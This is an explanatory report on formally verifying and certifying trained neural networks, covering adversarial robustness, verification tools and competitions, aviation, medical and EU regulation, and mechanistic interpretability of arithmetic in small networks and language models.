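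Tiny changes to a photograph can have a large effect on a classifier because a photograph contains so many numbers. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 brightness values. Suppose a classifier multiplies each value, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. An attacker could change every value by 1/255, about one step of brightness on a screen, raising those with positive weights and lowering those with negative weights. The total would move by 150,528 × 0.01 ÷ 255, or about 5.9. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and typically move the total by about 0.015. Deep networks are not simple sums, but this probably explains part of their weakness. It also explains how a network can do well on a held-out test and on randomly altered photographs, but still fail on photographs altered on purpose.

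The attacks also work outside the laboratory. *Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2020) mentions graffiti that made a classifier miss a stop sign, and added noise that made a classifier label a harmless skin mark as malignant.

Researchers first tried to make networks resist adversarial examples through training, for instance by adding such examples to the training set. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that researchers can usually say only that a particular attack failed to break such a defence. Stronger attacks later broke many of these defences. Dijkstra had made the same complaint about testing programs, and some researchers concluded, as he had, that they needed proofs.

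### The property that can be written down

A proof needs a specification, and nobody can write one for "shows a school bus". Researchers therefore settled on a weaker requirement called local robustness. Take a network f, an input x and a distance r. The network is robust at x if

for every x′ with distance(x, x′) ≤ r, f(x′) = f(x)

The distance is often the largest change to any single number in the input. With r = 1/255, the answer must stay the same when any or all of the values change by one brightness step or less.

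Alberti, Bobot and colleagues note in *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) that the field has concentrated on this property, which is well defined for any classifier.

The property captures very little of what people want, because it does not depend on what the photograph shows. A program that answers "cat" to everything satisfies it for every x and every r. No useful classifier can satisfy it everywhere, since the answer has to change somewhere between a cat and a dog. Each proof also covers only the neighbourhood of one known photograph, so a new photograph needs its own proof.

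The choice of neighbourhood depends on the task. Wing notes that for some vision tasks it would be more useful to cover rotated or darkened images than arbitrary changes to the pixels. She adds that a program that detects cars on the road should ignore a dented door, but one that inspects new cars at the factory should not.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Many networks use a unit called a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which returns its input if that is positive and returns 0 otherwise. A network with two such units is enough to show how the proofs work:

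y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

Suppose a network's input x can be any number from 0 to 2, and an engineer needs to know that its output y never exceeds 1.2. Testing cannot prove this because it cannot cover every value of x. The method of proof that needs the least computation is interval arithmetic, which calculates lower and upper bounds on the values at each step.

1. x is between 0 and 2, so ReLU(x) is too.
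2. x − 1 is between −1 and 1, so ReLU(x − 1) is between 0 and 1.
3. y is therefore at least 0 − 1 = −1 and at most 2 − 0 = 2.

These limits are valid but too loose to prove anything about 1.2. The true range of y is 0 to 1. Interval arithmetic gives a wider range because it treats the two units as unrelated. For y to reach −1, x would have to be 0 in one unit and 2 in the other.

Splitting the range at x = 1, where the second unit switches on, solves this. Below 1 the second unit returns 0, so y = x, which runs from 0 to 1. Above 1 both units are on, so y = x − (x − 1) = 1. The network is linear on each piece, so these two calculations give exact bounds on y for infinitely many inputs.

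A network with n units can have up to 2ⁿ pieces, because each unit can be on or off. With 300 units, that is up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰, too many to check one by one.

### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is quick to check, but a method that always quickly determined whether a property holds is unlikely to exist, because it would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found a fast general method.

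The best-known of those problems is satisfiability, which asks whether some choice of true and false makes a logical formula true. ReLU units can compute logical operations. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, then "a or b" is 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b), which is 0 only when a and b are both 0. The expression x − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between, so it can rule out values that are neither true nor false. Any logical formula can therefore be turned into a network that produces a certain output for some input exactly when the formula can be true.

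NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and real networks are often easier to verify. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities. It temporarily allows a ReLU's input and output values to be inconsistent, and repairs these inconsistencies one at a time. It splits a unit into an "on" case and an "off" case only after that unit has needed five repairs. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about a tenth of the units settled the rest.

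They tried it on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises drones how to avoid other aircraft. Engineers had computed the advice in advance and stored it in a table of over two gigabytes. That was uncomfortably large for certified aircraft equipment, so the engineers trained 45 networks of 300 units each to imitate the table in less than three megabytes. Each network takes the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and scores five possible pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong left or right turn.

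These engineers, unlike the makers of a face detector, could define a right answer. Reluplex proved that the network advises a strong right turn if the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left. It also proved that none of the 42 networks concerned ever advises "clear of conflict" in certain situations with another aircraft directly ahead.

Reluplex had less success with other properties. It proved one for 41 networks, after about 110 hours of computing in total, but ran out of time on the other four. For another, it found an input on which the network disagreed with the table. Katz and colleagues planned to correct this by retraining the network. Retraining can change every weight, so the earlier proofs about that network would no longer apply and would have to be run again.

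Proving that the advice is as intended also does not prove that the aircraft will miss each other, because that depends on how they move afterwards. Katz and colleagues left this second proof for later work.

### Bound propagation with branching

Most of the strongest programs now use a method between interval arithmetic and full splitting. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines and passes these lines, instead of single numbers, through the network.

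In the small network, the second unit receives z = x − 1, which lies between −1 and 1. Over that range, ReLU(z) is never above the line (z + 1)/2, and never below the line αz for any α between 0 and 1. The first unit is always on, so ReLU(x) = x. This gives two limits:

y ≥ x − x/2 = x/2, which is at least 0

y ≤ x − α(x − 1), which is at most 2 − α

With α = 0 the upper limit is 2, no better than before, but α = 1 gives the exact limit of 1 without a split. The lines can reach this limit, which the intervals could not, because they account for both units' dependence on the same x.

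A large network has a separate α for every uncertain unit, and the leading programs set these values by gradient steps, much as training sets weights. Any α between 0 and 1 gives a valid limit, so this procedure for improving imprecise results produces a proof at every step, and stopping early only makes the limit looser.

Lines alone are not always enough to prove a property. If x can range from −1 to 2, neither unit is always on, and the best lines give a range for y of −1/3 to 4/3. That proves that y stays below 1.5 but not that it stays below 1.2. The program then splits the range of x into two branches at 0. Below 0 both units are off and y = 0. Above 0 the earlier calculation applies and gives a range of 0 to 1. This single split completes the proof, although the network's units switch at two points. On large networks, splitting this way can save an enormous amount of computation, because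 the program drops a whole branch as soon as its limits are tight enough to prove the property there.

### A statistical guarantee

Randomised smoothing, a method from Cohen and colleagues, builds a new classifier from an existing one without examining the network's internals. It makes many copies of the photograph, adds random noise to each, runs the original classifier on them, and returns the most common answer.

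The guarantee comes from considering the worst case. Let σ (sigma) be the standard deviation of the noise, and let p be the probability that the original classifier gives the top answer on a noisy copy. Of all classifiers with that p, the easiest to upset is one with a straight boundary that leaves a fraction p of the noisy copies on one side. The boundary then lies at a distance

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

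from the photograph, where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a fraction p of a bell curve lies. If an attacker moves the photograph by less than R, more than half of the noisy copies stay on the same side, so the answer stays the same. If σ is 0.5 and p is 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and R is about 0.64.

Distance here means straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. At a distance of 0.64, an attacker can change one brightness value by 163 steps out of 255, or all 150,528 values by only 0.42 of a step each. The attack at the start of this section changed every value by one step, a distance of 1.52, so the guarantee does not cover it.

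Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of the input. They used a lower estimate with at most a 0.1 per cent chance of leading to a false certificate. As with Rabin's test for primes, this limit holds even if an attacker chose the input. Because p is estimated by sampling, the method can certify a radius of only about 3.8σ, even if the network gives the same answer for all 100,000 copies.

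The method assumes nothing about the original classifier, so it works for networks of any size. In 2019 it was the only method with a guarantee that had been shown to be workable on full-size ImageNet photographs. One smoothed classifier was right on 67 per cent of the test photographs without any attack, and its answer was both right and certified to a distance of 0.5 for 49 per cent. Another was right on 57 per cent without any attack, and both right and certified to a distance of 1 for 37 per cent. Each certificate took 110 seconds to compute. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, and the original one is as easy to fool as before.

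### The competition of 2026

Since 2020 researchers have compared their verification programs in an annual contest, VNN-COMP. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A program scores 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for an incorrect result. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94 per cent), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The program uses bound propagation with branching.

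The winner's results on some of the problem sets were as follows.

| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence filters for chatbots | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Networks inside databases and video streaming | 33,000 to 37 million | 194 | 0 | 0 |
| Photographs in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
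| VGG16, an ImageNet classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

In the original studies, some of the problems on the aircraft networks took days, and some never finished. The 2026 winner settled all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds each.

The 94 per cent depends mostly on which problems people submitted, so it does not measure how much of machine learning people can now verify. Nearly a third of the problems came from the sentence filters, which are tiny, and the organisers of several other sets removed the easy problems to make the contest harder.

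The sentence filters also show that a property can differ from what it is meant to test. One filter decides whether somebody is asking if they are talking to a robot. The people who built the set took a sentence, generated rewordings of it, turned each into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained all the lists. The property holds if the filter gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The property failed in 662 of 1,080 cases, but each counterexample is a list of 30 numbers that may not correspond to any sentence.

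Proof is more clearly useful for the networks in databases. One kind predicts where a record is stored, and the property to be proved is a limit on how far off the prediction can be. An engineer can state that limit exactly and rely on it when building the rest of the system.

A network's type, as well as its size, affects how hard it is to verify. The winner proved all 18 properties of VGG16, which has 138 million parameters, though some of them allowed changes to only a single pixel. But it settled only 123 of the 200 problems for the vision transformers, which have fewer than 80,000 parameters. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, multiply and divide intermediate results in ways that are hard to enclose tightly between straight lines. Another program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but the judges marked ten of its results on other sets as incorrect. A false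 proof would be hard to detect in this set, because its makers had removed the problems for which they could find a counterexample.

Training networks specifically for provability lowers their accuracy. In one set of such networks for the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the best for changes of up to two brightness steps classified 83.5 per cent of test photographs correctly, and the verifier could certify the answer on 66.0 per cent. For changes of up to eight steps, the network of the same design classified 57.2 per cent correctly, and the verifier could certify 35.5 per cent.

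### Whether to trust the verifier

Verification programs can be wrong, so the competition's organisers test them with problems whose answers are known. Some of these problems are logical formulas turned into networks, and others have hidden counterexamples. Even the winner had one result marked as incorrect, and the program that came fourth had 94.

Most verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but the network runs on rounded numbers, so a proof may fail for an input very close to the boundary. In earlier years the judges accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one program could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the judges required the input of a counterexample to meet the limits exactly, and they ran the network on one fixed version of the software. They still allowed a discrepancy of 0.0001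 in the output, but a counterexample that needed this allowance could not count against another program's proof.

Alberti and colleagues also note that engineers often rescale an input before the network receives it, and that the specification may not mention this step. The proof then applies to a slightly different program from the one people run.

The organisers eventually want each verifier to output a proof that a separate checker can confirm, as in conventional program verification. The checker could confirm the proof regardless of who or what wrote the verifier, which matters more as verifiers become harder for people to review. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created the second-place program, vibecheck, in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code. It settled 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than the winner.

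### Language models

The largest language models have trillions of parameters, thousands of times as many as VGG16. Memory is one obstacle to verifying them. Vorobyov and Ilyushin explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) that the standard programs for bound propagation must fit all their working figures on a single graphics chip. They adapted two techniques from the training of large models to spread the work over several chips.

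More chips would not make it possible to test every input. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) argues that a verifier that can only run the model and look at its answers must, in the worst case, try every permitted input. The older model GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of just ten tokens. As with Dijkstra's multiplying circuit, the solution is to reason from how the model is built, or to restrict the inputs to a set with a simple description.

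*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tries to use the internal workings of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, to certify that the model's next token stays the same when the numbers representing the text change very slightly. At a radius of 0.002, the method certified 20 of 50 samples. The certificates depend on a safety factor of 2, which the researchers chose because a smaller factor had produced some false certificates and this one produced none in 450 trials. Since the safety factor rests on testing, the certificates are not proofs. The changes are also presumably much too small to turn one word into another.

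*BEAVER* (2025) gives a different kind of guarantee, a range that must contain the probability that a model will produce a forbidden response. Suppose a reply must not contain a certain private address. The program explores the tree of possible replies token by token and uses the model's probabilities to calculate how likely each branch is. If finished replies without the address have a total probability of 0.6, replies that already contain it 0.1, and unfinished replies 0.3, then the probability of a leak is certainly between 0.1 and 0.4. This range narrows as the program explores further.

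The researchers used this method to test models with 4 to 70 billion parameters for leaked private data, insecure code and abusive language. It works at that size because it needs only the model's probabilities for one prompt. Changing even one word of the prompt requires a new calculation. The method also requires a rule that a program can check, and such a rule is available for detecting a known address but not for detecting bad advice.

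### What Rice's theorem rules out

Some people argue that a general proof of safety is impossible in principle, and they often cite a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953. Rice proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program has a given property of what it computes, if some programs have the property and others do not.

A checker that could tell whether any given program will ever print the word "launch" could also tell whether any given program finishes. To test a program P, it would check a new program that runs P silently and then prints "launch", because the new program prints the word exactly when P finishes. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell whether any given program finishes, so no such checker can exist.

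In *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021), Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used an argument of this kind to conclude that no procedure can determine for every program whether running it would harm people. The conclusion is correct, but it does not rule out proofs about individual programs, such as the proof of Euclid's algorithm.

A trained network is also much simpler than a program in general. The ACAS Xu networks always finish after the same number of operations, and their five 32-bit inputs allow only about 10⁴⁸ combinations, so trying them all would in principle settle any question about the networks. Verification is hard because it takes so much computation. An AI system that runs a model repeatedly, with ample memory and access to other programs, is closer to the general programs covered by Rice's theorem. Even then, people can choose to run only what a checker has passed.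 The theorem does mean that a checker that never passes an unsafe program will reject some safe ones.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In May 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed a programme of this kind in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Clark Barrett, who had worked on Reluplex, was a co-author, as were Szegedy and Wing. The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a limit on the probability of harm instead of a certainty.

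This goes well beyond local robustness because the specification is about the world instead of the network's output. It can also avoid the problem of network size, since the proof may concern a small controller or a single plan that a large model produced. Proofs about code that a model writes work on the same principle.

For example, suppose a large network drives a car, and a small program brakes whenever the distance to an object ahead falls to the stopping distance. For a speed v and a braking deceleration a, that distance is v²/(2a). At 20 metres per second, with a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, it is about 33 metres. If the object stands still and the brakes act at once, the car will not hit it whatever the network does, so this guarantee does not require verifying the network.

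On ice the deceleration might be 1.5, and the car would need 133 metres. The proof would still be valid, but its world model would be false. This is the critics' main point. In August 2024 Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that strong guarantees about the physical world need both a detailed model of it and accurate measurements of its present state. He thought neither would be available soon for the threats that worry people most, such as those involving biology or human behaviour.

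Supporters can reply that a world model only has to be cautious. If the small program always assumed ice, the guarantee would hold on dry roads too, but the car would have to keep 133 metres from everything ahead. Yoshua Bengio, another co-author of the proposal, and his colleagues worked out a less extreme version in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). Their method weighs several theories of the world by the evidence and judges each action by the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible. They proved limits on the probability of harm under this rule, but the limits hold only if the true theory is on the list of those considered, which somebody has to supply.

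The limit that Krentsel and colleagues describe for all proofs about programs therefore applies to the 2024 proposal too. The proposal is convincing for systems whose surroundings engineers already model well, such as aircraft, power grids and braking cars. It is more practical in those fields than it was in 2024 because proofs and verifiers are becoming easier to write. It is much harder to apply to a language model that gives advice, because the harm depends on what the reader does next.

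## 2018 to 2026: how aviation, medical and EU rules treat trained software

Regulators approve aircraft software for service without a mathematical proof that it is correct. For conventional programs they rely mainly on DO-178C, a 2011 standard that sets out how makers must specify, write, test and document the code.

### Tracing code to requirements

Engineers first assign the software a level based on how serious its failure would be, from A if it could destroy the aircraft to E if it would not affect safety. Zietsman (2026) explains in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* that at level A every requirement must lead to code and tests, and every piece of code must lead back to a requirement. Code with no requirement behind it counts against the maker even if it works.

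Suppose a requirement is that thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft after landing, open only if the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has selected reverse. The programmer writes:

if on_ground and selected then open

Testers write tests from the requirement and then measure how much of the code those tests ran. At level C the tests must run every statement, which a single test with both conditions true does. At level B every decision must also come out both true and false, so the testers add a case with both conditions false. But those two tests would also pass if the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and". Level A requires evidence that each condition can change the outcome by itself, so the testers add two cases, each with only one condition true, which reveal the mistake.

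If some code never runs, the testers have missed a case, somebody has left out a requirement, or the code should not be there.

According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), no recorded crash of a commercial aircraft was caused by a failure in software certified under DO-178C. This holds only if one excludes the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Software on those aircraft pushed the nose down in response to one faulty sensor, much as its makers had specified. DO-178C is good at ensuring that code meets its requirements, but like a correctness proof, it cannot ensure that the requirements are right.

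### What happens to these steps with a network

The learned doubling program from the start of this report has one line, which returns w × x. One test runs the whole program, whether w is 2, 1.94 or 700. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer make the same point about real networks in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. Every input exercises all of a network's units to some degree, so one test can give 100 per cent coverage without showing whether the weights are any good.

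The value 1.94 also can't be traced to a requirement, because it comes from two noisy measurements. The code that multiplies by it can still be traced and tested in the usual way, but that code is the same whatever the network has learned.

The difficulty with a trained network is that nobody can derive its outputs from the requirements. Some accounts attribute this to randomness. EUROCAE, the European body that writes standards for aviation equipment, describes AI systems on a working group's page as fundamentally non-deterministic. That is true of a chatbot that draws its words at random, but the outputs of a trained network are in themselves neither random nor unpredictable, as Bezzecchi and colleagues rightly say.

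### Learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants to make up for this with evidence about the data and the training, an approach it calls "learning assurance". Aviation Today (2021) quotes EASA's view that the main challenge is to guarantee that training on samples will generalise to unseen operational data.

Consider a network that finds runways in camera images. Its developers would have to do roughly the following:

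1. Define the operating domain, such as the distances, light, weather and types of runway for which the network is meant.
2. Show that the data cover this domain and have correct labels, and keep separate sets for training and testing. If the domain includes rain at dusk, so must the data.
3. Record how they produced each version of the model, measure its performance on independent data, and estimate how much worse it could be on new inputs.
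4. Freeze the weights and show that the model still performs as well on the aircraft's computer. If they change that computer later, they must work out which evidence they need to produce again.

A requirement can then limit how many runways the network misses within the domain, which specifies its average performance rather than its result on every input. The third step is also the hardest to meet by mathematical proof, since most of the proved limits on generalisation are still loose, so developers will rely largely on tests.

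EUROCAE and the American standards body SAE International are writing a joint standard along these lines, ED-324/ARP6983. The slides *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) limit its first issue to fixed models trained on labelled examples, in software up to level C. The standard has been delayed repeatedly. The slides gave a target of June 2026, and EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gave the third quarter of that year.

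| Text | What it covers | State |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, issue 2 | AI that assists people or works with them | Published March 2024 |
| EASA concept paper, issue 3 | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation | Draft of June 2026; comments closed on 12 August |
| EASA proposal NPA 2025-07 | General requirements for trustworthy AI in aviation | Draft of November 2025; comments closed in March 2026 |
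| ED-324/ARP6983 | Development of fixed models, up to level C | Listed as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026 |

*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 EASA had not yet published its replies to the comments on NPA 2025-07, and that a second proposal with requirements for particular fields of aviation was to follow. Until the rules are final, manufacturers agree special conditions with EASA case by case.

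The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has started from individual applications. One, from Collins Aerospace, is for a small level D network that suggests a cruising altitude, which the pilot can accept or reject. It replaces a program that needed more computing. Bezzecchi and colleagues, including Cofer of Collins, report that the FAA thinks the draft standard focuses too much on the development process and too little on the finished network. The FAA wants measurements of the network itself, including its expected error and how much its output changes when an input changes slightly. This criticism seems fair because, although DO-178C is also largely about process, following it produces a design that people can read.

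### A billion flight hours

The limit at level C is easier to understand given the safety target for large airliners. Regulators want each possible catastrophic failure to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. The figure comes from old accident records, which showed about one serious accident per million hours, a tenth of them due to the aircraft's systems. Regulators divided the resulting rate of one per ten million hours among an assumed hundred possible catastrophic failures.

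By the 3/n rule, showing with 95 per cent confidence that a system fails no more than once in a billion hours takes about three billion hours of testing without a failure. One aircraft would have to fly day and night for some 340,000 years to reach that total, and a thousand aircraft would need about 340 years.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument about ordinary software in the early 1990s. No conventional program has passed such a test either, and DO-178C does not assign failure rates to software. People trust level A software because they can check its requirements, design and code against one another. They cannot do most of those checks on a trained network, so they have to rely on the test, which cannot demonstrate the target failure rate.

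At level C the target is roughly one failure in 100,000 hours, so 300,000 hours without a failure are enough. A hundred simulators could run them in about four months, though the result depends on how accurate the simulation is. EASA says it will not accept learned components at levels A and B at first. Its stated reasons are the lack of operational experience and accepted methods, but the number of test hours needed at those levels also supports the decision.

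### Approving a retrained model in advance

Medical regulators have a different problem because makers want to keep improving their models. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a program that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs without a doctor's interpretation. In its maker's trial of 900 patients, it correctly identified the disease about 87 per cent of the time. The program did not keep learning after approval, so clinics bought the same version that had been tested.

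Retraining on new photographs could improve such a program. But under US rules a maker needs fresh clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and retraining can alter every weight. With a conventional program, changes are occasional, and a reviewer can usually look at the lines that changed and check what depends on them. Case-by-case review therefore worked tolerably well for conventional programs, but a model that its maker wants to retrain every month would be under review almost all the time.

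The FDA handles updates to trained models through predetermined change control plans, which Congress wrote into law in 2022. The maker describes the changes it intends to make, how it will make and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can release an updated model that meets its conditions without a new submission. Changes outside the plan go through the normal process. A plan for an eye-scanning program might allow retraining on photographs from a new camera, provided that the program still detects at least 87 per cent of cases on a fixed kind of test.

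The FDA is therefore approving a procedure for producing models, including ones that do not exist yet, which makes the acceptance test much more important. Suppose a model that is too weak has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck. If the maker tests 20 such models, each on fresh photographs, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. A sound plan must limit the number of attempts or make the test stricter.

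### Which programs count as AI in EU law

The EU's AI Act of 2024, which covers far more than aircraft and medical devices, defines an AI system mainly by whether it "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The system may adapt after deployment but does not have to, so a neural network that stays fixed after training counts. The Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people.

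In February 2025 the European Commission published guidelines, which do not bind the courts, on how to apply the definition. They place four kinds of program outside it:

- basic data processing, such as sorting a database or adding up a spreadsheet
- classical heuristics, such as a chess program that searches ahead and scores positions by a hand-written formula
- simple predictions, such as using last week's average temperature as tomorrow's forecast
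- established methods of mathematical optimisation, with linear and logistic regression as examples

The last group is the most awkward because it seems to put the learned doubling program, a linear regression, outside the Act, even though the program learned its rule from examples by gradient descent. A version with a hidden layer, trained in the same way, would fall inside the Act. According to the guidelines, although the methods in this group can infer, they do not go beyond basic data processing.

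Logistic regression turns a weighted sum into a probability, and lenders have long used it to score applicants. The Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use. The guidelines can be read as excluding regression only when it is used for optimisation, so a lender would be unwise to assume its scoring formula is exempt.

Samuel's checkers program would probably count as AI because it learned its weights, while a similar program with hand-set weights would not. The guidelines also include early expert systems for medical diagnosis, although these reason from rules that people wrote. The legal definition therefore does not match the distinction between exact and learned programs. A short definition probably could not do better, because there is no sharp boundary between the methods.

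The Act's bans, for instance on social scoring, have applied since February 2025, and its duties for makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Its duties for most high-risk uses were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties to December 2027 at the latest, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The high-risk duties apply to aircraft only through aviation law. EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 to write them into that law, but it is still a proposal, so they do not yet bind aircraft makers.

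### Does learning break the chain from requirement to test?

Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University and Michael Wagner argued in 2016 that machine learning undermines the usual way of engineering safe vehicles. Engineers normally work from requirements to design to code, then back up through tests that match each level. In a learned system, the training data replace the requirements, and there is no readable design. A tester cannot tell whether a network has learned to recognise pedestrians or something that happened to appear with them in the training data. The network may also fail on rare cases that nobody thought to collect.

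One reply is that engineers in other fields routinely rely on statistics. Designers of aircraft structures use strength values that 99 per cent of a material's specimens exceed, with 95 per cent confidence. If they assume nothing about how strength varies, they can test 299 specimens and use the strength of the weakest, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) describes how a car industry standard deals with automatic emergency braking. Engineers estimate from road data how often rear-end collisions happen without the system, then use that rate to work out how many kilometres of driving data they need to show that the system does not cause harm more often.

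Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, argues that conventional software rarely had the full chain either. Much of what people want from a program never gets into its requirements, and engineers normally stop when the result is good enough. She proposes "sufficient correctness", with a threshold that rises with the consequences of failure and the likelihood that nobody will notice a problem in time.

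The reply is convincing for an altitude adviser or an eye scan, where a tester can sample the conditions of use and some errors are tolerable. It is weaker for the most dangerous functions. A beam that holds ten tonnes will also hold nine, so a few tests cover the loads in between, but a network that recognises one photograph may fail on another that looks the same. Testing 299 specimens supports a claim about one failure in a hundred, and the designers' safety margins provide much of the remaining assurance.

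Koopman and Wagner suggested letting the learned part act while a simpler conventional program, built to the highest standard, checks it and intervenes when necessary. The small braking program described earlier is such a checker, and its rule concerns distance and speed, which engineers can specify. A checker for the runway finder would need another source for the runway's location, such as satellite positioning and a map, and would be of little use at an airfield where those were missing or wrong.

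## 2022 to 2026: what trained networks compute inside

Engineers cannot trace a network's weights back to a requirement, but researchers can try to work out after training what the weights compute, which they call mechanistic interpretability. Its results can help show whether training, which improves an imprecise answer step by step, ends in an exact rule, a rough one or a mixture. Arithmetic gives the clearest evidence because everyone agrees on the right answers.

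### A small network that adds on a clock

In 2022 researchers at OpenAI reported that some small networks start to do well on new examples only long after they have fitted the training examples perfectly, an effect they named grokking. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied the internal workings of such a network to find out what happens between those two points.

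Nanda and colleagues trained a single-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and return the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. Judging by the layer sizes, the network has about 227,000 parameters. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training sum right, but its accuracy on the test sums stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the training sums, when it rose quickly to nearly 100 per cent.

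The network had learned to add by rotation:

1. It turns a into the angle 2πka/113 and represents that angle by its sine and cosine. It does the same for b. Here k is a whole number, the frequency, which sets how far the clock hand turns for each hour.
2. It combines the two angles with the school formula cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B, and the matching one for the sine.
3. For each possible answer c, it computes the cosine of the combined angle minus the angle for c. This is 1 if c is right.
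4. It repeats this for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), adds up the cosines and returns the c with the highest total.

One frequency would be enough if the arithmetic were perfect, but several make the method much more robust. These are the scores for some answers to 100 + 50 if the five frequencies count equally:

| Possible answer | Frequency 14 alone | All five frequencies |
|---|---|---|
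| 37 (right) | 1.000 | 5.00 |
| 36 | 0.712 | −1.97 |
| 45 | 0.998 | 1.40 |
| 53 | 0.994 | 2.59 |

With one frequency, a tiny error could make 45 score higher than 37. With five, no wrong answer scores above 2.59, so the cosines can be quite inaccurate without changing the result.

Nanda and colleagues confirmed the account by altering the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from its output raised the loss sharply. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70 per cent, so the rest had been slightly worsening its predictions. They also replaced the outputs of 433 of the 512 units in the network's middle layer with values predicted by a trigonometric formula. This raised the loss by only 3 per cent and changed no answer from right to wrong.

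The trained network's answers are exact, although its parts are approximate. Its average loss on the unseen sums was 0.00000024. A single wrong answer would have meant giving the right answer a probability of no more than a half, which would have raised the average over those roughly 8,900 sums to at least 0.00008. Since the network also got every training sum right, it is correct on all 12,769 inputs. Testing every input would also have established this, but it would not have revealed how the network does the sums, which examining its internals did.

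It also explained the late jump. During the first 1,400 passes the network memorised the training sums. Over the next 8,000 it gradually built the rotation method, but its accuracy on unseen sums hardly moved because the memorised answers still interfered. Training penalised large weights, and the rotation method needs smaller weights than memorising does, so the penalty eventually removed the memorised part. Accuracy jumped only during this last stage. Without the penalty or a similar restraint, the networks never generalised. Nanda and colleagues could not predict in advance when the jump would come.

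Training does not always find this method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which changing the training settings produced a qualitatively different mechanism for the same sums. Rotation keeps appearing, though. According to *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026), a network that generates pictures of the answers also generalises late and relies on the same trigonometric formulas.

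### How language models add

A language model learns arithmetic only as a small part of learning to predict text. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps.

The model adds the two numbers using two paths at once. One path estimates the sum, here at around 92. The other handles only the last digits and works like a memorised addition table, with an entry for "6 plus 9 ends in 5". The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer. In this simplified picture, the estimate only needs to be accurate to within about five. An estimate of 89 would have led the model to answer 85, which is ten too low.

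Anthropic found the same table entry active in text that contains no sum, such as when the model completed a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year of publication for each volume is 1959 plus the volume number. When the researchers swapped the entry for the one that adds 9 and 9, the model's predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the entry performs the addition attributed to it.

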